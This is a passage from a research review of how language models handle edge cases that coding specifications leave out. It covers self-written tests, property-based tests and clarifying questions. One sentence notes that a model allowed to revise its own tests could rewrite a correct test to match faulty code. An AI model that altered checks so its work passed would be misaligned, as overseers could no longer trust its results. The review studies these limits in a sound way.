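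*Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found somewhat larger benefits from reasoning for Qwen3-32B. Reasoning raised the model's average score from 71.1% to 76.5% on HumanEval Pro, where each solution must reuse the answer to a simpler problem. On BugsInPy, a collection of real Python bugs, the score rose from 3.5% to 7.9%. The gain on MBPP Pro, from 68.1% to 69.5%, could have been due to chance. Across the four reasoning models in the study, longer traces were not reliably associated with higher accuracy. Qwen3-32B showed no significant loss of accuracy when it wrote answers from only the first half of a stored trace.

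Huang and colleagues also labelled what the models were doing in each part of 104 traces. Checking a proposed answer, which includes trying edge cases, made up 34.3% of the labelled parts when models wrote new code but 4.8% when they fixed bugs. Bug-fixing prompts often included a failing test, and the models spent most of those traces locating the fault and planning a repair.

Neither study scored edge cases separately, and both used older open models. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini met more unstated requirements than Llama 3.3 70B did, which hints that reasoning helps. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from reasoning.

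## Whether models can find the missing cases by writing their own tests

A test checks what the code does, so it is more demanding than a reasoning trace, which can mention an edge case while the code stays the same. Many coding tools have a model write tests for its own code and then repair the code until the tests pass. To test a case that the specification omits, the model has to supply both the input and the correct output, with no more information about what the author wanted than it had when it wrote the code.

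### One draft and several sets of tests

Haeri and Ghelichi designed an experiment to find out whether any benefit from self-written tests comes simply from having more tests to catch bugs, or depends on taking the expected answers from a full statement of the required behaviour. They wrote 26 small Python tasks, each with a short ticket, a list of rules, a reference solution and a hidden test suite that covers somewhat more than the rules. One task, `clamp(x, lo, hi)`, forces a number into a range. Its rules are to return `lo` if the number is below `lo`, `hi` if it is above `hi`, and the number itself otherwise, and to raise an error if `lo` is greater than `hi`. The ticket leaves out the error rule.

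Each run had four steps:

1. A model read the ticket and wrote one draft of the function.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote tests without seeing the draft.
3. If any test failed, Sonnet 4.6 used the failures to repair the draft.
4. The hidden suite decided whether the final code was correct.

Only the prompt in the second step differed between conditions. For ordinary tests, the tester received the ticket and an instruction to check the function thoroughly. For edge-prompted tests, it was also told to cover invalid inputs, error conditions and boundary values. For planned tests, it first divided the task into separate behaviours and then wrote one test for each. For rule-based tests, it received the full list of rules and wrote one test per rule. In another version, it received the same rules as a paragraph. The number of tests equalled the number of rules, except in one condition with twice as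 many ordinary tests. Property-based tests, which generate many inputs automatically, work differently and are described below.

The main results cover eight tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote three drafts per task, 48 in total, and 30 of them failed the hidden test suites.

| Tests | Buggy drafts caught, of 30 | Final code correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38% |
| Ordinary | 0 | 38% |
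| Ordinary, twice as many | 3 | 42% |
| Planned | 2 | – |
| Edge-prompted | 18 | 60% |
| Rules as a paragraph | 27 | – |
| Property-based | 28 | – |
| Rule-based | 30 | 100% |

Of the 48 drafts, 18 were correct from the start. The edge-prompted tests caught bugs in another 18, but the repairs fixed only 11 of those, which brought the share of correct programs to 60% (29 of 48). A repair based on a failing test for a page number of 0, for instance, may still accept a page size of 0.

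The number of tests and the use of planning made little difference. The results depended mainly on whether the tester had the rules, in whatever format. The paragraph version missed three drafts, all for one task, dividing a sum of money. The tester had the rule for that task but didn't write a test that exposed the bug.

These 30 buggy drafts are all six drafts of just five tasks. The other three tasks (comparing version numbers, finding a median and merging intervals) produced no bugs. The models therefore made the same few omissions repeatedly, as they did in DevIntent. When Haeri and Ghelichi counted each of the eight tasks once, rule-based tests had only a marginal advantage over edge-prompted tests (p = 0.06). They then added ten similar tasks. Across all 18, the rule-based tests led to more correct code on nine and tied on the rest. If neither kind of test were better, the chance of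 rule-based tests winning all nine untied tasks would be (1/2)⁹, or about 0.002.

### A page below 1 and a range that runs backwards

In the task `paginate`, the function returns one page of a list, with pages numbered from 1. The faulty drafts didn't check the page number. One of them computes a starting position and slices the list from there. Given page 0 of [1, 2, 3] with two items per page, it returns an empty list. For page −1 it returns [1], because Python counts negative positions from the end of a list. The hidden rules require an error for any page below 1, and the edge-prompted tests caught the missing check in all six drafts.

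The same kind of prompt caught the missing check in `clamp` in only two of six drafts. Over six attempts, the edge-prompted tester wrote only two tests that expected `clamp` to raise an error. A typical draft returns `max(lo, min(x, hi))`, so `clamp(5, 10, 0)` gives 10, which is above the upper limit of 0. Haeri and Ghelichi call this edge case non-obvious. One likely reason is that 10 and 0 are each valid and only the combination is wrong, whereas a page number of 0 looks suspicious by itself.

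It is less clear that a reader of the ticket should have known the answer. According to the NumPy documentation quoted in *Quirky behavior of numpy.clip* (2022), a blog post, NumPy's version of the function doesn't check the order of the bounds. By the formula in the same documentation, it would return 0 for this input, while the draft returns 10. Rust's standard `clamp` stops the program instead, which agrees with the hidden rule. A competent reader could infer the input contract, that the lower bound should not exceed the upper, but would have to guess what the function should do when it does. The two-in-six result is therefore good evidence that the tester seldom thought of the input, but much weaker evidence that the tester misunderstood what the author wanted.

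### Property-based tests

An ordinary test pairs one input with one answer, such as [1, 2, 3] and 3 for a function that finds the largest number in a list. A property-based test instead checks a property that should hold for every valid input, using a program that generates many inputs. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) uses the property that the largest number equals the last item of the sorted list. The test's generator never produces an empty list, which is sensible because an empty list has no largest number, but it means that the person or model writing the test has already decided which inputs are valid.

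Property-based tests, which use random inputs, and example-based tests each catch some bugs that the other misses. Tanaka and colleagues ran both kinds of test, written by Claude Sonnet 4, on 16 of HumanEval's original reference solutions that fail the larger HumanEval+ suite. Each kind caught 11 of the faulty solutions, and together they caught 13. Both caught a date checker that rejected the 31st of every month. The researchers had removed tests that contradicted the problem description, so these figures don't measure how often the model wrote incorrect tests.

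In Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment, property-based tests written from the ticket alone caught 28 of the 30 buggy drafts. This is the best evidence in the main study that a model can find missing cases without anyone listing them. But two of the 15 sets of property-based tests also rejected the correct reference solution for reading Roman numerals.

He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PGS*, argue that properties are more reliable than self-written examples because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. On 100 programming-contest problems, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote correct code 63% of the time and checked solutions correctly 87% of the time. On the hardest third, the figures were 32% and 76%. Their system also discards any property that conflicts with the examples in the problem statement, which raised overall checking accuracy to 93%. A filter like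 this can't remove an invented rule about an edge case the specification leaves out, because no example covers that case.

### Requirements that the tests invented

Two sets of tests rejected the Roman numeral function because they required "IIII" to raise an error. The hidden rules forbid invalid characters but not four I's in a row, and the reference solution converts them to 4. Clock faces often show IIII, so accepting it is reasonable. Many programmers would still want a strict parser that accepts only IV for 4, and they could have written the same test.

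Another example is `excel_column`, which turns a number into a spreadsheet column name, so that 1 becomes A and 27 becomes AA. The specification asks for a positive integer. Haeri and Ghelichi had the tester write three sets of edge-prompted tests, and every set required `excel_column(0)` to raise an error. The reference solution returns an empty string, so they count the tests as wrong. But openpyxl, a widely used Python spreadsheet library, raises a `ValueError` for column 0. Zero is not a valid input, and the specification doesn't define what should happen when it is given. The tests should not have ruled out an empty string, but nobody had any reason to expect one, because it was an incidental choice in the reference solution.

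Haeri and Ghelichi report that edge-prompted tests wrongly failed correct code in 33% of checks, compared with 0% for rule-based tests. The figure comes from three tasks. Three of the 36 expected answers in the edge-prompted tests were wrong, all for `excel_column(0)`, so the tests rejected correct code every time for one task and never for the other two.

Invented expectations also lead to wrong repairs. On six additional tasks, edge-prompted and rule-based tests each caught 40 of 42 buggy drafts, but the final code was correct 78% of the time with edge-prompted tests and 96% with rule-based tests. Almost all of the difference came from one function that formats a duration. The hidden rules omit units with a value of zero, so an hour is "1h". The edge-prompted tests required "1h 0m 0s", and the repaired code produced that instead. Both formats are reasonable, and the choice between them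 seems to be the author's.

Tests that wrongly reject correct code do the most damage when most of the code is already correct. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) found that, on HumanEval and MBPP, self-written tests failed correct programs more often than they caught wrong ones. Researchers report the opposite fault more often. Of the 83 studies reviewed in *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), 38 reported weak or missing checks, while only 11 reported checks so strict that they rejected correct behaviour. The review notes that these counts may not reflect how often each problem occurs.

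### Stronger models and other developers' models

A stronger code model made fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones were harder to catch. Haeri and Ghelichi repeated the eight tasks with Claude Opus 4.8 writing the drafts and allowed two rounds of repair in the edge-prompted condition.

| Author of the drafts | Correct without tests | Buggy drafts caught by edge-prompted tests | Correct after edge-prompted tests | Correct after rule-based tests |
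|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 11 of 15 | 62% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 7 of 15 | 62% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% | 2 of 11 | 62% | 100% |

The smallest model with rule-based tests did better than the largest model without any. This is a practical argument for writing rules down, but the smallest model had more information than the largest.

GPT-5.3-codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash also completed the whole procedure on 12 tasks, each writing its own drafts, tests and repairs. GPT-5.3-codex wrote 36 drafts, of which 18 were buggy. Edge-prompted tests caught 16 of the 18, and 72% of the final code was correct. Rule-based tests caught all 18, and all of the final code was correct. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 24 buggy drafts. Edge-prompted tests caught 20 of them, and 72% of the final code was correct, while rule-based tests caught all 24, and 92% was correct. Both models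 therefore found most of the omissions when the prompt asked for edge cases. Much of the remaining gap arose because they lacked information about what the repaired code should do.

More elaborate methods didn't close the gap. In one, GPT-5.3-codex listed the requirements it saw in the ticket, wrote tests from that list, and revised both its code and its tests for up to three rounds. It reached 72%, the same as with edge-prompted tests. Because it could change the tests, it sometimes had the chance to rewrite a correct test to match faulty code. Rereading the code without tests was even less reliable. Haiku 4.5 broke three correct functions and fixed none, which lowered its score from 38% to 25%. Sonnet 4.6 improved from 38% to 50%, and Opus 4.8 stayed at 54%.

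Haeri and Ghelichi also had six models write new tests for the same 48 drafts through another service, the model interface in Microsoft's VS Code editor. In these results, reported in an appendix, Sonnet 4.6's edge-prompted tests caught all 30 buggy drafts, compared with 18 in the main experiment. The services may use different settings, but 18 isn't a stable measure of how many buggy drafts Sonnet 4.6 can catch. It can write a test for a range that runs backwards, but it doesn't do so consistently.

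Without the rules, the other testers in that comparison traded off catching buggy drafts against accepting correct ones. GPT-5.5's edge-prompted tests caught 93% of the buggy drafts but also rejected 56% of the correct ones. Opus 4.8's edge-prompted tests rejected no correct drafts but caught only half of the buggy ones. With the rules, both models caught every buggy draft and rejected no correct ones.

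### How much the rules give away

The tester's rules state nearly all the behaviour that the code is graded on. A rule for `clamp` says that reversed bounds must raise an error, and the hidden suite fails any draft that doesn't raise one. A tester that catches this bug after reading the rule has followed an instruction. Haeri and Ghelichi reply that the hidden suites are broader than the rules and that testing from the rules sometimes failed. On four tasks they had held back, only 61% of the final code was correct with rule-based tests, compared with 25% with edge-prompted ones. In one of these tasks, which splits a list into chunks, a rule requires a chunk size of at least 1. The tester tried a size of 0, for which the draft happened to raise an error, but missed that the draft mishandled −1.

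This reply shows that knowing a rule doesn't guarantee a good test, but not that the rules and the grading are independent. When the researchers removed the validation rules from the list, detection fell from 30 drafts to six. When they gave the tester a single rule per task, chosen from those about errors and invalid input, its tests still caught the bug in 70% of checks.

Letting the model write the rules is a fairer test of inference. Haeri and Ghelichi gave Sonnet 4.6 each ticket and function signature and asked for as many rules as their own list had. Tests based on these rules caught 47% of the buggy drafts, but none for `clamp` or Roman numerals. For `clamp`, the model's fourth rule covered what happens when the two bounds are equal, which no draft got wrong.

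The researchers then asked the model to prioritize errors and boundary conditions. Tests based on the new rules caught every buggy draft, including those for `clamp`, but they also rejected 33% of the correct drafts, up from none. For example, one rule made Roman numerals case-sensitive, so a test rejected code that accepted "iv". The model could evidently identify the missing cases once the prompt asked for them, but it couldn't tell how the author wanted them handled. In several cases, no reader could have worked that out from the ticket.

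### Tasks with an outside authority

Haeri and Ghelichi chose tasks whose tickets omit rules, and the benefit seems to depend on that. On eight tasks where the difficulty lay in the algorithm, 45 drafts contained no bugs, so the tests had nothing to catch. On 24 HumanEval+ problems, tried with five models, only 22 of 360 drafts were buggy. Rule-based tests caught 13 of them, and edge-prompted tests caught 14.

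The researchers also wrote the rules and the correct answers, which could favour their method, so they added tasks whose answers come from elsewhere. Six of these, such as parsing internet addresses, web colours and ISBNs, follow published standards or common conventions. In the others, a model rebuilds functions from Python's standard library, the machine-learning library transformers, the language toolkit NLTK, and packaging, which handles version numbers. Sonnet 4.6 wrote the tests for all the results in the table.

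| Source of the correct answers | Buggy drafts | Bugs caught: edge-prompted | Bugs caught: rule-based | Correct code rejected: edge-prompted | Correct code rejected: rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards and conventions | 29 of 34 | 32% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Python standard library | 15 of 32 | 83% | 100% | 68% | 0% |
| transformers and NLTK | 10 of 28 | 40% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| packaging | 14 of 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

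These results make it unlikely that the researchers produced the effect by inventing convenient answers. On the standards tasks, eight sets of tests written with prompts to cover edge cases together caught only 15 of the 29 buggy drafts, and the last six sets caught no additional ones. On the standard-library tasks, tests written to run as many paths through the code as possible caught only 37% of the bugs.

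The outside sources don't establish whether a reader could have inferred the answers. Haeri and Ghelichi still chose the functions and decided what each ticket would omit. A standard helps only a reader who knows it applies, and experts disagree about some of the edge cases. One test, for example, uses IP addresses with leading zeros, such as 192.168.010.001, which Python's `ipaddress` module accepted until 2021. Three of the six tasks in this group, including converting names like HTTPServer to lower case with underscores, follow conventions rather than a formal standard.

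The researchers gave each standard-library function a neutral name. When an earlier version of the tickets used the real names, the models reproduced the functions' behaviour almost perfectly. This suggests that they knew the behaviour and were missing only the fact that the ticket called for it. Without the name, a tester would have to guess details such as how Python's `textwrap.shorten` treats repeated spaces. With packaging, the edge-prompted tests reasonably expected a malformed version number to raise an error, but the library returns it unchanged. The 100% rejection rate comes from only two correct drafts.

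Nobody chose the real libraries' answers to suit the experiment, but many of those answers look incidental to someone who has only the ticket. Together, the experiments strongly support telling the tester the rules. They support a narrower claim about inference, that models often miss invalid inputs unless the prompt tells them to look for such inputs.

### Tests written after the code

In the experiments described so far, the tester never saw the draft. Haeri and Ghelichi also tried showing the draft to the tester. Edge-prompted tests then caught none of 24 buggy drafts, down from seven, because the tester treated the faulty behaviour as intended. Rule-based tests still caught all 24.

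In ordinary use, a model often writes code first and then writes tests in the same conversation. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) studied this in *On the risk of coding before testing*, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. They collected faulty programs that each model had written for HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, keeping only those that failed at most half of the benchmark's tests. Tests that the model wrote after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests that it wrote in a fresh session from the task description alone.

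Tests written from the description caught more faults even though they often ran fewer of the inputs that triggered them. The most likely explanation is that the other tests reached the faulty behaviour and recorded it as correct. Asking the model to reason step by step before writing tests didn't help. When Konstantinou and colleagues weakened the MBPP descriptions, tests based on them still did better than tests from a model that had seen both the full description and the code. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports a similar bias, with only about 3% of tests exposing the bug when the prompt contained the buggy code.

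*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that if a model misreads a requirement, its code and its tests can agree with each other and both be wrong. Writing the tests in a fresh session doesn't always prevent this, because two sessions with the same model have the same training and may misread the requirement in the same way. The paper leaves open whether using different models would be better.

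Tests that coding agents write during a repair seem to make little difference to whether it succeeds. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. With its usual prompt, GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of these issues and solved 359. When the prompt required a test file, it wrote them for more than 90% and again solved 359, with 27 issues newly solved and 27 newly failed. When told not to write test files, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer issues and DeepSeek v3.2 solved nine fewer, which could be due to chance. A missed edge case lowers these scores only if SWE-bench's own tests cover it. The agents also used their test files mostly to print values and see what the code did. Of the checks they wrote,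 more than half required one exact value, and fewer than one in ten accepted a range of values or expected an error.

Reading the code is more useful when the code is correct. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the repaired version of each file for 90 past bugs at Google. An agent that first wrote a contract, stating what each function requires and guarantees, produced tests that caught 63.2% of the original bugs in at least one of five runs. This was 9.8 percentage points more than an agent that wrote tests directly. The tests caught the bug in 54.9% of cases when the contract included the rule that the bug had broken, and in 19.4% when it didn't. Because the model could read the correct behaviour in the code, the study measures how well it extracts rules from code, which is easier than inferring them from a ticket.

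### Later models

Nobody appears to have repeated Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment on later models. In the closest follow-up, *Spec-Driven PBT*, Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write property-based tests for 25 applications, each built by coding agents from a detailed requirements document. One tester wrote its first properties from the document before looking at the code, and the other saw only the code. Together they found 169 likely bugs, including 56 found only by the tester with the document, 43 found only by the tester without it and 70 found by both. Another copy of Opus 5 judged which findings were genuine, and people who checked a sample of 25 agreed with it every time.

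Mishandled input made up 49% of the bugs that only the code-reading tester found, but 16% of those that only the other tester found. In a shopping application, for example, a customer who left the quantity blank got one item, because the code treated an empty value as missing and substituted 1. In an events application, the registration form checked a user name as typed, but the program normalised its Unicode characters before storing it, so anyone whose name changed couldn't log in. The requirements didn't mention normalisation. The tester found the problem by requiring the stored name to match the one the form accepted.

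Code can reveal inputs that might cause trouble, but it doesn't always show how the program should handle them. In the same study, a chat application had two versions of the rule about which members may remove others, and only one allowed removal between members of equal rank. Both testers found the conflict. The requirements allow such removals, but the tester without access to them proposed changing the correct version to match the wrong one.

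A program's maintainers can sometimes say what it is meant to do. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran test-writing systems based on Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash on ten established programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Of these, 44 duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and fixed 23. Some of the unconfirmed reports may be based on invented requirements, but others may still be waiting for an answer.

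## Stating the edge cases, asking about them, or probing for them

A model can learn about an edge case missing from the specification while it is still writing the code, not only after a maintainer answers a bug report. The specification's author can state the behaviour, the model can ask about it, or, if a working program already exists, the model can run that program to see what it does.

### Asking people to write the rules

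Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, had people come up with the rules themselves, whereas Haeri and Ghelichi gave their testers a finished list. The 72 participants had all taken courses in requirements engineering, the craft of working out what software should do. Each wrote one Python program with the help of ChatGPT-4o. Half wrote a function that suggests free meeting times on a given day, and the other half wrote one that decides whether limited resources can satisfy a set of requests.

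Everyone with the same task read the same short description, but they had to write different amounts before prompting the model. A third wrote nothing, and a third filled in a basic template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest filled in a detailed template, whose headings included invariants (properties that must always hold), forbidden behaviour, edge cases and tie-breaking rules. Each program was then run on 33 hidden tests.

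| Result | No template | Basic template | Detailed template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tests, average out of 33 | 21.54 | 19.67 | 11.38 |
| Edge-case tests failed | 48.15% | 47.92% | 31.02% |
| Invariant tests failed | 92.71% | 85.42% | 31.46% |
| Programs that passed every test | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

The detailed template supplied headings but no answers, and participants who used it had the same description as everyone else. The drop in failures therefore suggests that trained people could infer much of what the tests required once a form prompted them for it. But filling in a long form also makes people plan, and Onagh and Nayebi acknowledge that they measured the effect of the whole exercise, not just the wording. DevIntent has no comparable evidence from human readers.

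Failures on edge-case tests fell by about a third, compared with two thirds for invariants, even though the template had a heading for edge cases. Some participants may not have thought of the right inputs. Others may have written rules down but left them out of the prompts, which on average included only 60% of the items in the detailed specifications.

Participants may also have chosen a different rule from the one in the tests. Onagh and Nayebi based the tests on the task descriptions and on "plausible domain rules". The meeting description says that times should respect "typical working hours" but doesn't define them. A participant who explicitly specified 8:00 to 18:00 could still fail a test based on 9:00 to 17:00. Some failures in every group are therefore probably false failures, which may help explain why only one of the 72 programs passed every test.

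The statistical evidence is mixed, and the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. A direct comparison of the three groups gives a large, significant difference (p < 0.001). In a second analysis, which adjusted for the task, the detailed template cut failures to an estimated 0.48 times the level without a template (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.93). This result was significant before correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.029) but not after it (p = 0.205). The second analysis may be too cautious, because it treats failures as a count with no upper limit, whereas no program could fail more than 33 tests.

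The templates also changed how people judged their own programs. Participants without a template overestimated their score on the hidden tests by about 23 percentage points, those with the basic template overestimated by about 6, and those with the detailed template underestimated by about 22. Onagh and Nayebi describe the detailed template's effect as better calibration, though the error is almost as large as with no template. Underconfidence is probably the safer mistake, since a developer who doubts the code is more likely to check it.

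It is harder to tell which headings made the difference. A test was more likely to pass if the specification listed invariants (the odds were 2.62 times as high) and less likely if it listed acceptance criteria (0.37 times as high). But only the detailed template had a heading for invariants, and only the basic one, as printed in the paper, had one for acceptance criteria, so these figures may largely reflect the difference between the groups.

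### When extra detail helps

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, instead removed one constraint from each problem description. They tested ten models on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, whose problems have much longer descriptions. The models' scores fell by an average of 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval but only 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, fell from 95.7% to 86.0% on HumanEval and from 51.1% to 49.6% on LiveCodeBench.

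LiveCodeBench descriptions often give the same information in several places. One problem asks for the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. The altered version drops the words "distinct" and "positive" but keeps an example in which n = 5 and k = 4 give 18. A careful reader can recover both rules from this example, because five ones would give 5 if repeats were allowed, and there would be no smallest sum if negative numbers were allowed. HumanEval docstrings average 231 characters, so a rule deleted from one may not appear anywhere else.

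Removing a constraint sometimes turned a wrong program into a correct one. One LiveCodeBench problem asks for the shortest route that visits every city in a road network. The correct answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest path between two cities. Given the full description, a model subtracted the longest single road instead and got 14 rather than 11. It used the right formula after Akli and colleagues deleted the upper limit on road lengths. They suggest that the limit, together with a warning about overflow, had led the model to take a wrong shortcut.

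That may be what happened, but their wider evidence for such effects is weak. Almost any change of wording can change a model's program, occasionally for the better. On LiveCodeBench, deleting a constraint fixed an average of 29 programs per model and broke 39. Akli and colleagues take the improvements shared by several models as a sign that some descriptions systematically mislead models. Twenty-seven problems improved for at least two models, but about 30 would have if each model's improvements had been scattered at random over the 1,055 problems. These results give someone writing a specification no reason to leave out an edge-case rule.

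General advice to handle edge cases is less useful than a specific rule. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b and several sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with five system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any request. Each longer prompt kept the earlier instructions and added one. The third told the model to handle invalid inputs with exceptions "as appropriate", and the fifth told it to handle enough edge cases "to pass all potential unit tests". More detailed prompts didn't reliably produce more correct code. The effect varied with the model and the other settings, and was larger in Java than in Python.

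Neither instruction specifies what a function should return for null. "As appropriate" leaves that to the model's default, and "all potential unit tests" doesn't specify what the tests will contain. Such an instruction can still help a model check for something it would otherwise miss, as prompts about edge cases did for Haeri and Ghelichi's testers. But it can also lead the model to reject input that the author wanted to accept.

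A sentence such as "raise an error if the first number is larger than the second" gives both the input and the result. It helps most when nothing else in the specification settles the case, and adds little if an example already does.

### How a model decides to ask

The author of a specification can't state a rule for a case they haven't thought of. Clarifying questions shift the task of finding that gap to the model, but the model must then determine when a question justifies interrupting the author.

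ClarifyGPT (2024), an early system, asks a question when programs sampled from the same prompt behave differently. It therefore misses gaps in the specification that every sample fills in the same way, and a bug in one sample can trigger a needless question.

Edwards and Schuster (2026) split the job between two agents in *Ask or Assume?*. One looks for missing information so that the other can repair the code without also having to check for gaps.

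Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, start from the questions. Their system has a model list many possible questions about a specification, each with two plausible answers, A and B. It discards questions that don't concern the required behaviour or that the specification already answers. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume answer A and three that assume answer B, then runs all six on at least seven inputs. Let o_A(x) be the output that at least two of the three A programs give on input x, and define o_B(x) in the same way. The system keeps the question only if

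o_A(x) ≠ o_B(x) for at least one input x

For the range ticket, one question might be whether "5-1" should produce an empty list or a countdown. If the A programs return [] and the B programs return [5, 4, 3, 2, 1], the question passes. Requiring two programs to agree reduces the risk that a bug in one makes a pointless question look important.

This check may work badly for invalid input, because the test inputs have to be valid under both answers. If one answer is that "5-1" is invalid and should raise an error, a strict reading of that condition would exclude "5-1", and the check would have no input that could distinguish the two answers.

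### How researchers score the questions

The usual method is to delete something from a complete specification and see whether the model asks for it. To build *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), two PhD students deleted one to three details from each of 419 LiveCodeBench problems. They wrote a key question for each deletion and took the answer from the deleted text. The model can either submit code or ask one question at a time. GPT-4o judges whether each question matches a key question. If it does, the model gets the answer. Otherwise, the model is told that there is no ambiguity on that point.

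Recall is the share of key questions that the model asks, and precision is the share of its questions that match a key question it hasn't already asked. Another score, the turn-discounted key question rate (TKQR), rewards asking early. Let n be the number of questions the model asks and K the number of key questions. Let hᵢ be 1 if question i matches a new key question and 0 otherwise. Then

TKQR = [Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ hᵢ / log₂(i + 1)] / [Σᵢ₌₁^min(n,K) 1 / log₂(i + 1)]

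Suppose a problem has two key questions and a model asks three questions, the second and third of which match them. Its TKQR is (0 + 0.63 + 0.50) / (1 + 0.63), or 0.69. A model that asks one of the two key questions and then stops scores a perfect 1, because the denominator then has only one term. TKQR should therefore be read alongside recall, which would be 50% for that model.

Models don't always need to ask a key question, because the remaining text sometimes still contains the answer. In one problem, a program adds cards to a stack and removes them. Fang and colleagues deleted the sentence saying that the stack always has at least one card. The model started with an empty stack, and its program crashed. But the shortened description still said that the stack began with 100 cards and that there would be at most 100 operations, so it could never be empty when a card had to be removed.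 In another problem, they removed an example showing that a palindrome had to be as short as possible, but the description still asked for a "shortest palindrome". In both cases, the model broke a requirement that it could have read or worked out without asking.

Li, Wu and Chang (2026) removed much more in *ClarEval*, using GPT-4o to rewrite 750 problems from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench in three ways. One version omits the goal, another omits constraints such as the sort order or the treatment of empty lists, and the third replaces precise terms with vague ones. For example, a request to sum the even numbers in a list becomes a request to "process" the list. A simulated user answers the model's questions from a script. If the script doesn't cover a question, the user has no specific requirements and tells the model to follow standard best practices, which leaves the choice to the model.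 Real users often have no preference about an edge case either.

GPT-4o solved 89.02% of problems when it had the missing information and an average of 8.94% when it had to guess. This gap doesn't reliably measure how well GPT-4o infers edge cases, because nobody could infer from a request to process a list that the task is to sum its even numbers. Even omitting only the constraints can remove most of the task. In one example, "Find the shortest palindrome that starts with the given string" becomes a request for "a palindrome using the given string".

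### How often models ask, and about what

Models ask much more when their instructions require it. In ClarEval, every agent was told to ask about missing details rather than guess. GPT5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the missing details over a conversation, and Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93.0%. Aider, a coding tool that also ran GPT-5, recovered only 39.6%, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model.

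ClarifyCodeBench lets the model either ask questions or write code, and its problems need an average of 1.65 questions each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 questions per problem and GPT-5 asked 0.70. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason before it answered didn't help, and its average fell to 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, more than necessary, but many of its questions weren't about what needed clarifying.

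Fang and colleagues later ran newer models on the same benchmark. They allowed five questions per problem and added 80 complete problems where any question counted as unnecessary. The table compares models that decided for themselves with models that used CONTRA.

| Model | Key questions asked, model alone | Key questions asked, CONTRA | Precision, model alone | Precision, CONTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
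| GPT-5-mini | 14.3% | 34.6% | 20.6% | 36.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.0% | 36.5% | 41.8% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.1% | 36.7% | 59.3% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.8% | 44.3% | 44.7% | 58.7% |

When GPT-5.5 asked questions, more than half were about something that mattered, but it left about 85% of the key questions unasked. ClarifyGPT's method, used with GPT-5-mini, asked more of the key questions (37.4%), but only about one in seven of its questions was key. That last figure may be slightly unfair, since a sensible question about a gap that the annotators hadn't created also counts as not key.

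The ClarifyCodeBench scores also cover ten types of missing detail, and edge cases are only one of them. A typical edge-case question is what to return when no valid solution exists. Undefined terms and output formats are the most common types, so a model could score well overall while rarely asking about edge cases.

None of these results shows how often models ask without being encouraged to. Even *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks that lets the agent decide whether to ask, adds the instruction "Use the ask_user tool to ask the user for any missing details." According to *The Silent Guessing Problem* (2026), a blog post, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that coding agents given ambiguous instructions almost never ask for clarification.

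Running a model inside a coding tool doesn't necessarily make it better at asking questions. Fang and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B in Claude Code, where it asked 6.3% of the key questions, and in OpenHands, where it asked 8.4%. When the problem's specification was already complete, it still asked at least one question on 32.5% of problems in OpenHands, compared with 5% in Claude Code.

### What the answers add

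In the CONTRA experiments, asking more of the key questions led to only slightly better code. CONTRA more than doubled the share of key questions GPT-5.5 asked, but the model solved 64.6% of the incomplete problems, compared with 62.5% when it decided for itself whether to ask. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 56.1% to 57.3%. Differences this small could be due to chance.

There are several possible reasons. Some of the deleted details were still recoverable, as in the card problem, and a model's default may often have matched the missing rule. The problems are also public, so a model may have memorized the full version. And an answer can't help a model that couldn't solve the problem even with all the details. In the original ClarifyCodeBench study, GPT-5 solved only 52.5% of the problems when given the complete descriptions, compared with 41.1% when it had to ask for what was missing.

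Answers made a much larger difference to repairs. Edwards and Schuster tested agents on a version of SWE-bench Verified whose issue reports lacked important context. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about their paper, gives these results for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

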